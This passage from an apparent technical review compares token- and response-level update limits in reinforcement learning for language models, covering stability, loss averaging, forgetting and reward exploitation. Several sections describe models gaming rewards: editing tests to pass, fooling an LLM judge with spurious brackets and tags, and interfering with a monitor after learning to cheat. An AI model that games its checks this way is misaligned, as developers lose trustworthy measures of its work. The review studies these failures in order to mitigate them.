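- **Direction.** Hu and colleagues' mask removes a token whether the update would move its probability further away or back. If rounding alone makes a token's probability 0.50 in one engine and 0.45 in the other, its binary KL is 0.005, and the mask blocks the update that would correct it. Qi and colleagues block only further decreases.

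The failure more likely came from combining a two-sided mask with a tight threshold than from two-sided masking alone, since SAO trained large models stably with a two-sided mask and a very wide range. Differences in setup could also matter. Hu and colleagues took one update per batch on asynchronously generated text, while Qi and colleagues took four updates per batch with a model that already wrote long chains of reasoning.

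Qi and colleagues' test could be far too strict if applied to whole responses. If each token had an independent 0.5% chance of failing, discarding every response with a failed token would remove more than 99% of 1,000-token responses.

### Uniform, prefix and response limits

Mao and colleagues compared limits on a larger scale while developing CPPO, which tightens the limit on a token when the prefix has already changed a lot. CPPO and DPPO used the same estimate of total variation and the same basic threshold, 0.15 or 0.20 depending on the model. They also ran two versions of Trust Region Masking, which discards whole responses. The table gives the average score on three years of the AIME.

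| Limit | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each token, uniform (DPPO) | 28.2% | 10.9% | 28.9% | 49.2% |
| Each token, given its prefix (CPPO) | 31.9% | 12.8% | 31.1% | 54.8% |
| Response, by its largest KL | 25.2% | 9.7% | 26.7% | 20.3% |
| Response, by its mean KL | 26.9% | 11.7% | 28.0% | 49.0% |

CPPO beat DPPO by 1.9 to 5.6 points. The gain was largest on the 30-billion-parameter model, where responses could be twice as long and the trainer took eight updates per batch. Because the two methods measure divergence the same way, the gain must come from how CPPO distributes the permitted change along the response.

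On Qwen3-1.7B, the team then added CPPO's two rules to DPPO one at a time. Gradually loosening the limit on later tokens helped, as did capping the average change of each prefix, and using both worked best. A soft version that shrinks gradients near the limit, instead of cutting them off, scored about the same as the mask.

Another control comes closer to changing only the unit. Mao and colleagues replaced total variation with KL, using a limit of 0.1 for a single token and 0.002 for the average. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, this performed better than DPPO when the limits applied to tokens and prefixes, but only matched it when they applied to the largest and mean KL of a whole response. This favours prefixes over responses, but the two rules probably removed different amounts of text, because the second discards the whole response if a single token exceeds the limit.

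The same difference may explain the score of 20.3% on the largest model, whose long responses and mixture-of-experts design make an isolated bad token more likely. Mao and colleagues used the thresholds each competing method's original paper recommended, so those methods might have scored higher with looser ones. In the CARM comparison, where several of the thresholds were tuned, every response mask beat a token mask on mathematics, but not on programming.

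The table measures accuracy better than stability, because each score comes from the best checkpoint within a fixed number of updates, so a run that later deteriorated would keep its best score. However, the curves for the three base models show CPPO ahead throughout training. Sampling noise also matters for the smaller gaps. Three AIME sets contain 90 problems in total, so 16 attempts at each problem give 1,440 results. If every attempt had the same 30% chance of success, a score would have a standard error of about 1.2 points, not counting variation between training runs. Because the problems differ in difficulty, the true standard error from sampling is somewhat lower.

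### How averaging can look like a limit

Changing how the loss is averaged can produce the same symptoms as a failed limit on policy updates. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to solve mathematics problems with a Python tool, then continued training in two separate runs from the checkpoint at update 900. The runs differed only in how they averaged the loss; both lasted about 150 updates and discarded responses by the same rule.

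| Measure | At update 900 | Averaging within each response | Averaging over all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses cut off at the token limit | 18.8% | 17.2% | 45.3% |
| Average length in tokens | 2,573 | 2,518 | 3,947 |
| Tool calls per response | 3.87 | 4.01 | 2.18 |
| Training reward | 0.430 | 0.477 | 0.403 |

If the team had changed the limit at the same time, they could easily have blamed it for the longer responses. The cause lies in how much weight successes and failures receive. FlashREINFORCE subtracts the average reward of the batch, so the advantages $A_i$ sum to zero. Averaging within each response preserves that balance. Averaging over all tokens multiplies each advantage by the response's length $T_i$, which leaves a total weight of

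$$\frac{\sum_iA_iT_i}{\sum_iT_i}=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(R,T)}{\bar T}$$

where $\operatorname{Cov}(R,T)$ is the covariance of reward and length across the batch, and $\bar T$ is the average length.

Suppose a batch contains two correct responses of 1,000 tokens each, with an advantage of 0.5, and two wrong responses of 3,000 tokens each, with an advantage of −0.5. Under token averaging, the correct responses contribute 0.125 and the wrong ones −0.375, so the update mostly lowers the probability of the sampled tokens. GRPO is less affected because its advantages sum to zero within each prompt, and answers to the same prompt tend to have more similar lengths.

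*Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of averaging under a token clip. Each training run lasted 500 updates and used DAPO's clipping range, advantages and sampling, so only the averaging differed. The paper's own method averages over tokens separately for successful and failed responses, then weights the two averages by the number of responses in each group. The table gives the average accuracy on six mathematics and programming benchmarks, at the peak and at the end of training.

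| Model and training problems | Within each response | Over all tokens | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8% to 34.5% | 36.0% to 33.6% | 36.3% to 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1% to 31.7% | 35.4% to 32.9% | 34.2% to 33.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5% to 44.8% | 48.8% to 43.6% | 49.3% to 47.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1% to 46.1% | 48.4% to 43.5% | 48.8% to 46.4% |

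Huang and colleagues conclude that token averaging suits the first model and response averaging the second. They explain that response lengths varied more in the first model, while the gap in length between right and wrong answers was larger in the second. The peaks and the final scores each fit this conclusion in three of the four rows, but not in the same three. Comparing only peaks can mislead, since in the last row token averaging had the higher peak but finished 2.7 points behind.

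The choice of averaging method changed the final scores by 0.8 to 2.7 points, about as much as most of the gaps between GRPO and GSPO in the earlier comparisons. DAPO averages over tokens and GSPO averages within responses, so a comparison of the two varies both the averaging method and the unit at which updates are limited, either of which can produce a difference of this size.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, advises developers to suspect the averaging if responses lengthen while accuracy stays flat, on the grounds that token averaging rewards length regardless of correctness. The covariance formula is more precise and shows that the effect depends on whether the longer responses succeed or fail.

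### Tool use in FlashREINFORCE and GRPO

Hu and colleagues also compared FlashREINFORCE with GRPO on mathematics with the Python tool. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stopped calling the tool within about 200 updates when trained with GRPO. With FlashREINFORCE, it was still making 3.25 calls per response at update 600 and averaged 37.0% on three benchmarks, against 30.3% with GRPO, although GRPO did better on one of them. With a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, FlashREINFORCE led by 67.1% to 60.3% at update 800. GRPO's accuracy dropped sharply twice during that run, even though its data were only about one update old, compared with about eight updates for FlashREINFORCE.

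GRPO clipped tokens, while FlashREINFORCE discarded whole responses. The comparison does not isolate the effect of this difference, because GRPO generated four responses to each of 32 prompts, FlashREINFORCE generated one response to each of 128 prompts, and the two methods calculated advantages differently.

Hu and colleagues' other runs suggest that feedback from failed responses mattered much more than the limit in sustaining tool use. When they kept the response limit but removed failed responses from the update, the 7-billion-parameter model made no tool calls at update 700, and its accuracy was 9.8% instead of 36.2%. When they kept only the most uncertain 20% of tokens in each failed response, calls fell to 0.03 per response. Removing the limit from the larger model barely changed tool use, with 1.80 calls per response compared with 1.76. Feedback from failures doesn't explain why tool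 use stopped under GRPO, because GRPO penalises failures too.

### Comparisons by other teams

Teams that did not invent any of the competing limits have less reason to favour one. The largest such study is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, and used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time. They fitted a curve to the success rate $R$ on held-out problems as the amount of computation $C$ grew:

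$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the starting success rate and $A$ is the ceiling the run approaches. $B$ sets how steeply performance rises, and $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation needed for half of the total gain. Separating the ceiling from the speed matters because a method that performs better early in training can end up with a lower success rate.

With an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics, GSPO and CISPO both reached a much higher performance ceiling than DAPO's token-level clipping. CISPO was slightly ahead of GSPO late in training. GSPO was not very sensitive to its clipping range, but some of its runs diverged partway through.

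This result is evidence against clipping tokens by their ratios, but it doesn't show that the response is the right unit, because CISPO did as well as GSPO without limiting how far the policy moves. Neither method drops a token because of that token's own ratio. Differences in importance weights could also have contributed to the result.

Khatri and colleagues chose CISPO for their final recipe. It trained stably for 7,400 updates on the 8-billion-parameter model and 7,100 on a large mixture-of-experts model, with performance close to what the curve had predicted. These runs are strong evidence against Qi and colleagues' conclusion that stable training always needs a trust region. However, the recipe also computes the final layer in 32-bit precision, which reduces engine mismatch and alone raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The team found that the averaging method mainly affected learning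 efficiency, although averaging by prompt gave the highest ceiling.

CISPO has done less well in other studies. It collapsed in Qi and colleagues' stability test and after 215 updates on Mao and colleagues' largest model. *ARLArena* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that "tolerant clipping", its term for CISPO and SAPO's soft gate, led to collapse in models trained to act over several turns, while GSPO improved steadily. In contrast, SAPO's developers saw their GSPO run collapse before their SAPO run.

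ARLArena compares the methods carefully. It first trains the model on successful examples, then tunes each method until its success rate is steady over the last fifth of training. It also tests averaging separately from clipping. But it introduces its own method, SAMPO, which uses GSPO's kind of clipping. It also splits each task into turns before training, so its "sequences" are single turns. Its result therefore supports a strict limit on each turn over a loose limit on each token, a comparison that changes both the unit and the strictness.

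Tuning changed results by as much as many of the differences between methods. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, Wang, Zhang and colleagues narrowed GSPO's clipping range twice, which first raised the success rate by 3.4 points and then lowered it by 9.9. Adding a penalty on distance from the reference model raised GRPO's success rate by 18.1 points.

*Grounded in Reality* (2025) compares GRPO, GSPO and CISPO for training models with 7 and 32 billion parameters to ask useful questions in a conversation. CISPO learned faster than GRPO and was the best of the three at choosing what to ask, but only about as good as GRPO at deciding when to stop. The runs lasted 385 updates, which is too short to provide evidence about long-term stability.

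### What a decisive comparison needs

A fair comparison should make each limit remove the same share of tokens, instead of giving each limit the same threshold. For example, researchers could adjust the thresholds during training so that token, prefix and response limits each remove 1% of tokens. They could then repeat this at 0.1% and 10%, in case the best unit depends on the rate. Runs that remove the same share of tokens or responses at random would show whether a limit helps because it removes harmful updates or because it makes the updates smaller.

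Each limit also needs several runs with different random seeds. Suppose training collapses half the time whatever the limit. With one run for each of two limits, there is a 50% chance that one will collapse and the other will not. With four runs each, the chance that all four collapse under one limit and none under the other is less than 1%.

The runs must also be long enough for late failures and differences to appear. In FlashREINFORCE, the run with the token mask reached 51.9% on AMC23 before it failed near update 1,200, and removing the response limit made little difference on AIME until about update 4,000. Researchers should report peak and final scores, entropy, truncation and the update at which each run failed. They should also have people or a separate model grade samples of the text, because none of those measures shows directly whether the writing still makes sense.

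## Whether any unit prevents reward exploitation

Reward exploitation occurs when measured reward rises without the result it was meant to track, as when a model passes its tests by editing them. It can happen even when training is stable and the model produces coherent text. Limiting how far updates move from the rollout policy keeps the surrogate objective close to the measured reward, but it doesn't bring the measured reward any closer to what developers want, whichever unit the limit applies to.

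### A thousand permitted updates

Suppose a coding model chooses between two options at one token. The first leads to cheating on the tests and earns a reward of 1, but the model takes it only once in 10,000 attempts. The second earns nothing. If each update raises the odds of cheating by 1%, the model changes as follows.

| Updates | Chance of cheating | KL from the original model |
|---|---|---|
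| 0 | 0.01% | 0 |
| 500 | 1.4% | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 68% | 5.6 |
| 1,500 | 99.7% | 9.2 |

Each update changes either token's ratio by at most about 1%, and moves the next-token distribution by a TV of at most 0.0025 and a KL of at most 0.000013. PPO's clip, DPPO's mask and the response tests based on the largest or mean KL would therefore allow every update. So would GSPO in a 1,000-token response, where the average ratio would be at most 1.00001. The KLs of all 1,000 updates add up to only about 0.003, because KL grows roughly with the square of a small change, so many small steps in one direction have a far smaller total KL than one large step to the same point.

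A tighter limit would slow the rise in cheating. With a total variation cap of 0.001 per update, the cheating rate would take at least 680 updates to reach 68%. But as long as the reward keeps favouring cheating, the cap only sets a minimum number of updates.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reach the same conclusion mathematically. They model how GRPO changes the total probability of wrong answers when a checker makes random mistakes. This probability falls toward zero if the checker accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, and rises toward one if it accepts wrong answers more often. For small learning rates, clipping affects only terms proportional to the square of the learning rate, so it does not change whether the probability rises or falls.

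They tested the model by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs, with GRPO's clip and no reference penalty. With a perfect checker, accuracy rose from about 12.8% to 20.8%. With a checker that accepted 60% of wrong programs and 50% of correct ones, accuracy fell to 0.16%. Random errors are simpler than a loophole a model discovers, but the experiment shows that a clip does not protect against a misleading reward.

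Only stopping the run or penalizing distance from a fixed reference model limits how far the policy can move in total. In the cheating example, the optimal policy under such a penalty has $e^{1/\beta}$ times the original odds of cheating. Cheating would settle at 1.5% with $\beta = 0.2$ and at 69% with $\beta = 0.1$, however long training lasted. The penalty would limit the growth of an equally rare correct solution just as much, so it helps against exploitation only if total distance is a good guide to when the reward stops being reliable.

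### True and measured reward as the policy moves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to provide the "true" reward. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then optimised language models against these. As the policy moved away from the initial model, the reward from the smaller models kept rising, while the true reward rose and then fell.

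They compared PPO with best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest measured reward. With $d$ as the square root of the KL from the initial model, these curves fitted the gain in true reward:

$$R_{\text{PPO}}(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d),\qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The PPO curve peaks where its derivative is zero, at $\ln d=a/b-1$, and the gain disappears at $\ln d=a/b$. The KL at which the gain disappears is therefore always $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the KL at the peak. With $a=1$ and $b=0.4$, true reward peaks at a KL of 20 and returns to its starting value at a KL of 148.

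Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty raised the measured reward at a given KL but not the true reward. The penalty made the policy stop changing sooner, so it affected true reward the way stopping training early would. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

They also observed that PPO's limit on each update makes the KL divergence from the initial model grow much more slowly. This indirect limit appeared to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, and they could not explain why. This is the best evidence here for limiting single updates, but it concerns how quickly the policy moves and does not compare the units at which updates can be limited.

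Total KL distance was a poor way to compare methods, because PPO took far more KL than best-of-$n$ both to raise the true reward and to lower it.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the true reward and found that the over-optimisation curve for PPO also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for response length did not remove over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

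Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a policy can usefully move when its reward model has learned from $M$ comparisons. In a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, they prove that the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards, $K$ is the KL allowance and $p$ is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If $p$ is 1, increasing the data from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the largest useful allowance from 7.1 to 13.3, and the ceiling on the gain by 37%. A fixed KL target can therefore be too loose for one reward model and too tight for another.

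Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward. Peak true reward grew roughly with the square root of $\ln M$, although $\ln M$ itself fitted almost as well. They selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model instead of training a policy, so the experiments did not test limits on policy updates.

### DPPO on learned preferences

In a rare comparison of two update limits under a learned reward, Qi and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B-It and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 with GRPO and with DPPO, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model. DPPO raised the measured reward faster for both models. For the Qwen model, the reward reached 51.3 at step 150 and 70.3 at step 450 with DPPO, compared with 36.7 and 45.2 with GRPO.

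They then tested the Qwen model on AlpacaEval 2.0, where another language model judges the tested model's answers against reference answers. One version of the score adjusts for length, because such judges tend to favour longer answers.

| Model | Win rate, adjusted for length | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.4% | 69.4% | 3,147 |
| GRPO | 77.1% | 72.2% | 1,756 |
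| DPPO | 80.9% | 79.9% | 2,003 |

The scores suggest that some of the improvement at step 150 was real, since a different judge also preferred the answers. They do not show that DPPO resists exploitation. Qi and colleagues chose step 150 because later checkpoints had higher measured rewards but lower AlpacaEval scores, which they attribute to reward hacking (exploitation). Early stopping therefore limited the exploitation, and they chose when to stop using the same benchmark they reported.

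The comparison also cannot show which method exploits the reward model more for a given gain in measured reward. GRPO's measured reward at step 450 was still below DPPO's at step 150, so the two methods were at different points of optimisation. A fairer test would plot the outside score against measured reward for both. Without that test, DPPO's faster rise could mean that it reaches both the peak and the subsequent decline sooner.

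### High reward at a small distance

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that exploitation can be harmful even when KL stays small, although Gao and colleagues' curves might suggest otherwise. In their proof, they write the measured reward as true quality plus an error and consider how often the original model produces responses with extremely large errors.

An error $X$ is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential:

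$$\lim_{x\to\infty}e^{sx}\Pr(X>x)=\infty\quad\text{for every }s>0$$

If the measured reward has a heavy tail of this kind, a policy can reach any average reward while keeping its KL from the original model arbitrarily small. It copies the original model almost all the time and occasionally gives a response whose measured reward far exceeds its true quality. If true quality is light-tailed, any gain in average quality vanishes as the KL approaches zero.

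Setting the probability of errors above a threshold $t$ to $10/t$ raises the average measured reward by about 10 or more. The table compares a heavy tail, $\Pr(X>x)=x^{-3}$, with an exponential one, $\Pr(X>x)=e^{-x}$.

| Threshold | New frequency of extreme errors | KL with the heavy tail | KL with the exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 10.0 |
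| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00029 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, more extreme responses make the same reward cheaper in KL. With the exponential tail, the cost stays near 10.

A limit on the probability ratio of a whole response would block the first heavy-tailed policy if it arose in one update, because extreme responses would become 100,000 times as likely. But 64 updates that each made those responses 1.2 times as likely would produce the same change, so a response-level limit also protects only temporarily.

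Training might not find such a policy. Policy-gradient training can reinforce only responses it samples, and at the second threshold the original model produces an extreme response only once in a trillion attempts. The policies in the proof also need not be optimal under a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty can raise true quality without limit if the errors and true quality are independent and both light-tailed, and true quality has no upper bound.

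They looked for heavy tails in two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found the rewards mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched directly for text that the larger reward model would score too highly. A policy that produced the best result 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the original model but gain less than 0.03 in reward.

A bounded reward rules out the extreme case. With pass-or-fail rewards of 0 and 1, a loophole used 0.1% of the time can add at most 0.001 to the average, so exploitation must become common before it raises the average much. The theorem therefore matters most for open-ended scores, such as the measured speed of a program, where a timing error could give an almost unlimited reward.

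### Limiting the states that a policy reaches

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose penalising changes in the policy's occupancy instead of changes in its action probabilities. Occupancy is how often the policy encounters each state and takes each action there, with later steps discounted.

The difference between KL at a single token and average KL matters for an agent that uses tools. Suppose a coding agent is about to edit a file, and one token determines whether the command changes the program or its tests. Training raises the probability of editing the tests from 0.001 to 0.5 and changes nothing else, so half of all attempts now continue with altered tests. The next-token KL is 2.76 at that token, but averages only 0.0028 over a 1,000-token attempt.

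A KL penalty over the whole response includes the full 2.76, but 276 harmless wording changes with a KL of 0.01 each would be penalized just as much. A penalty on the state of the files would depend on the altered tests, not the wording.

The theory assumes that the measured reward has a correlation $r$ with the true reward under the original policy. If $G$ and $\tilde G$ are the gains in true and measured reward, each divided by its standard deviation under the original policy, then

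$$G\ \ge\ \frac1r\Big(\tilde G-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, is the occupancy ratio's average under the new policy, minus 1. For example, with $r=0.8$ and $\chi^2=1$, a measured gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375, but a measured gain below 0.6 does not guarantee any true gain. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that, in general, almost none of the possible penalties on action probabilities can give a comparable guarantee.

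They prefer $\chi^2$ to KL because it grows in proportion to the ratio, whereas KL grows with the ratio's logarithm, so $\chi^2$ penalizes rare extreme behaviour much more heavily. In the heavy-tailed example, KL falls from 1.06 to 0.00029 as the threshold rises, while $\chi^2$ rises from 10,000 to 100 million.

Occupancy cannot be calculated directly, so a second network learns to distinguish the current policy's states and actions from the original policy's, and its output serves as the penalty. The table shows median true reward over five runs with the best penalty strength. Both penalties use $\chi^2$, so they differ only in whether they compare action probabilities or occupancy.

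| Environment | Original policy | No penalty | Penalty on action probabilities | Penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control, thousands | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control, thousands | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 |

In the glucose task, the measured reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. Slightly smaller doses barely change the action probabilities, but over time they move the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. In the traffic task, the measured reward is average speed, which the unpenalised policy raised by blocking the slip roads so that motorway traffic could move freely.

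The advantage of penalizing occupancy depended on what counted as a state. In the traffic task, a $\chi^2$ penalty on states alone scored −2.18, much worse than the penalty on action probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues also used the true reward to compare penalty strengths, but developers would not have that reward in practice.

The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that writes one response to a prompt, because the whole response counts as a single action. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained such a model, the choice of divergence made only a small difference: the true reward was 16.94 with $\chi^2$ and 16.81 with KL. Without a penalty, it fell from 16.37 to 9.16. They expect the two kinds of penalty to differ for agents that use tools or act over several turns, but they did not test such agents.

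For such agents, someone must decide which parts of the state count. If the state includes all the text so far, every change of wording produces a new state, and much of the advantage disappears. If it includes only the files, the penalty will not cover a deceptive message to the user. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) also criticizes GRPO and GSPO for not accounting for changes in which states the policy reaches, but it addresses stable training, not exploitation.

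### Flat maxima

An alternative is to let the policy move far but steer it towards places where the reward is more likely to be right. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* does this by penalising steep gradients:

$$\max_\theta\ J(\theta)-\gamma\,\|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2$$

Here $J(\theta)$ is the expected measured reward of a policy with weights $\theta$, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The idea is that true quality usually changes little between similar responses, so if a few extra brackets greatly raise the score, the reward is probably wrong. The penalty therefore favours flat maxima, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the reward. The trainer estimates the penalty by taking a small trial step along the gradient, recalculating the gradient and comparing the two gradients.

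The paper tests this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model as the judge. The judge saw the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. Without a penalty, the smaller of the two trained models learned to fool the judge with unnecessary brackets and invented formatting tags. The table shows true accuracy, with results from an exact answer check for comparison.

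| Training method | 0.5B model, judge | 1.5B model, judge | 0.5B model, exact check | 1.5B model, exact check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 41.0% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 75.7% |

These runs took one update per batch, so apart from engine differences, a token or response limit would have had nothing to remove. The larger model's accuracy still fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. This is stronger evidence than the 1,000-update example that exploitation does not require updates large enough to trigger a limit.

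The KL penalty helped with the exploitable judge but not with the exact check, where it reduced the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points. The gradient penalty did better in all four columns without restricting how far the model moved from the original. Each result for the larger model comes from a single run.

Another experiment in the paper trained a 3-billion-parameter model on learned preferences and stopped each run early according to its win rate. The final win rate was 44.2% without a penalty, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 59.2% with a gradient penalty. This is relevant to Gao and colleagues' comparison of the KL penalty with early stopping, because the first two win rates should have been about equal if the penalty had acted only like early stopping.

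If the reward has a broad, flat region of wrong answers, the gradient penalty could steer the policy into it. The theory supporting the penalty also assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes smoothly, and neither assumption holds exactly for text.

None of these experiments compares token-level and response-level limits while tracking both intended and measured reward, so there is no direct evidence on whether one unit delays exploitation longer than another.

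### Inherited and amplified errors

The optimum under a KL penalty preserves the relative odds of equally rewarded responses, so it also preserves the share of wrong answers among those a checker accepts. If the original model answers a problem correctly 20% of the time and gives an accepted wrong answer 5% of the time, a fifth of its accepted answers are wrong. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) point out in *Wrong the Same Way* that this share is the same at the optimum for every $\beta$.

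Actual training can change the mix of accepted answers, because all prompts share the same weights. Li and colleagues trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems, with a checker that also accepted one wrong answer to each. When every problem had a different accepted wrong answer, the checker rejected that answer on the other problems, so training made it less likely. Wrong answers fell from about 13% of accepted answers to 2.5%. When all the problems had the same accepted wrong answer, the checker never rejected it, and with GRPO the wrong share of accepted answers rose by 66 percentage points.

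A reference penalty pulls the model's mix of answers back towards the original mix, which is harmful if training was improving it. When the reward accepted a different wrong answer for each problem, raising the penalty coefficient $\beta$ to 0.3 stopped the share of wrong answers from falling and reduced true accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

Li and colleagues used a model with only about 100,000 weights and planted the wrong answers themselves, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to language models. They suggest that differences in how widely an error is shared could explain why some 2026 studies find that training only preserves a model's existing exploits while others find that it amplifies them.

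They also compared two repairs to a checker that accepted two wrong answers to each problem, one shared across problems and one specific to that problem. One repair removed the shared answer, and the other removed the specific ones. Both removed the same number of errors, but removing the shared answer gave higher true accuracy, by 8 points at one learning rate and 38 at a higher one. The checker's reward stayed at 0.973 or above in every case, so the difference would not have been visible in the training curve.

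## Which unit limits unintended changes in behaviour

Training can change aspects of a model's behaviour that the reward was not designed to change. The model may lose skills, as when GRPO-trained models stopped calling a tool. Its style may change, and its written reasoning may become harder to read or stop matching what it does. It may also act differently on prompts unlike those in training, for example by interfering with a monitoring system after learning to cheat on programming tests.

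A limit calculated from training responses detects some of these changes better than others. A new style appears in most responses, so a measure of total distance from the original model will usually detect it. The measure detects a lost skill only if the same shift in the model also affects its answers to training prompts, and it may miss changed conduct on other prompts entirely. Switching from a token limit to a response limit changes how the algorithm adds up differences within training responses, but the algorithm still measures those differences only on the training prompts.

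### Forgetting and KL on the new task

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) provide the best-known evidence that training prompts can predict lost skills. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task they trained dozens of models, some with GRPO and some with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate given answers. The GRPO runs used a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. At the same accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models' scores on unrelated benchmarks barely changed, while the supervised models lost much of their earlier ability, with the largest losses after mathematics training.

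A quadratic function of the forward KL from the original model, averaged over the new task's prompts, explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. Shenfeld and colleagues compared this KL with other measures in a small image classifier. They trained the classifier to tell odd digits from even ones and tracked how well it recognised clothing.

| Measure of change | Variation in forgetting explained |
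|---|---|
| Forward KL | 96% |
| Reverse KL | 93% |
| Total variation | 80% |
| Internal activations | 52% to 55% |
| Weights | 34% to 58% |

One explanation for why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning is that it trains on the model's own responses. On the chemistry questions, training only on the model's own correct answers worked much like GRPO. A method that also learned from wrong answers, but took them from another model, caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning.

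Suppose the original model solves a problem by a common method 15% of the time, by a rare method 5% of the time, and otherwise fails. Keeping only its correct answers gives a policy that uses the common method 75% of the time and the rare method 25% of the time, with a reverse KL of 1.6 from the original model. Supervised training on examples that all use the rare method gives the same perfect accuracy, but with a reverse KL of 3.0. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, policy-gradient training reaches the perfect policy with the smallest reverse KL.

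The experiments did not include training on responses from older policies, which is where clips and masks have most of their effect. The results show that the total distance matters, but they provide little evidence about the unit at which single updates should be limited.

### Replications and challenges

*GFT* (2026), a paper on combining imitation with rewards, partly replicates the result. Supervised fine-tuning moved a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model furthest from the original and caused the most forgetting, while GRPO kept it close and preserved most earlier skills. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found no association between KL and old-task accuracy under GRPO, but accuracy was stable in those runs, so there was little forgetting to associate with KL. With evolution strategies, which search by randomly perturbing the weights, accuracy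 fell as KL rose.

Supervised training on news and biomedical documents poses a stronger challenge to the rule. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) found correlations between training-prompt KL and forgetting that ranged from −0.55 to +0.54. Each correlation used only six points, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 in size to be distinguishable from chance. The result therefore doesn't confirm the rule in this setting, but it is only weak evidence against it.

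The KL penalty protected existing abilities unevenly. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 37.2% on hard mathematics before training on the news documents. After training, it scored 36.2% with the penalty and 23.9% without it. The penalty also lowered the model's score on the new facts, from 44.6% without it to 37.4% with it. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, instruction following fell from 85.3% to 68.1% without the penalty and to 64.9% with it.

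In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-VL-4B, a vision-language model, on a longer sequence of tasks. The five tasks included medical questions, navigation and financial charts. The table compares average accuracy immediately after training on each task with accuracy at the end of the sequence.

| Method | Just after each task | After all five | Drop in points |
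|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% | 22.5 |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 59.3% | 48.5% | 10.9 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% | 6.5 |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 14.1 |
| Continual policy optimisation (CPO) | 69.7% | 67.3% | 2.4 |

The model forgot a lot under reinforcement learning, but less than under supervised training. The KL penalty helped on this model, although Luo and colleagues found no consistent gain in final accuracy across model sizes. GSPO limits updates at the level of the response and GRPO at the level of the token, so the results also offer a rare comparison of how the two units affect forgetting. The model forgot more with GSPO than with GRPO, but it had also learned nearly 11 points more, so the comparison cannot show which unit protects old skills better.

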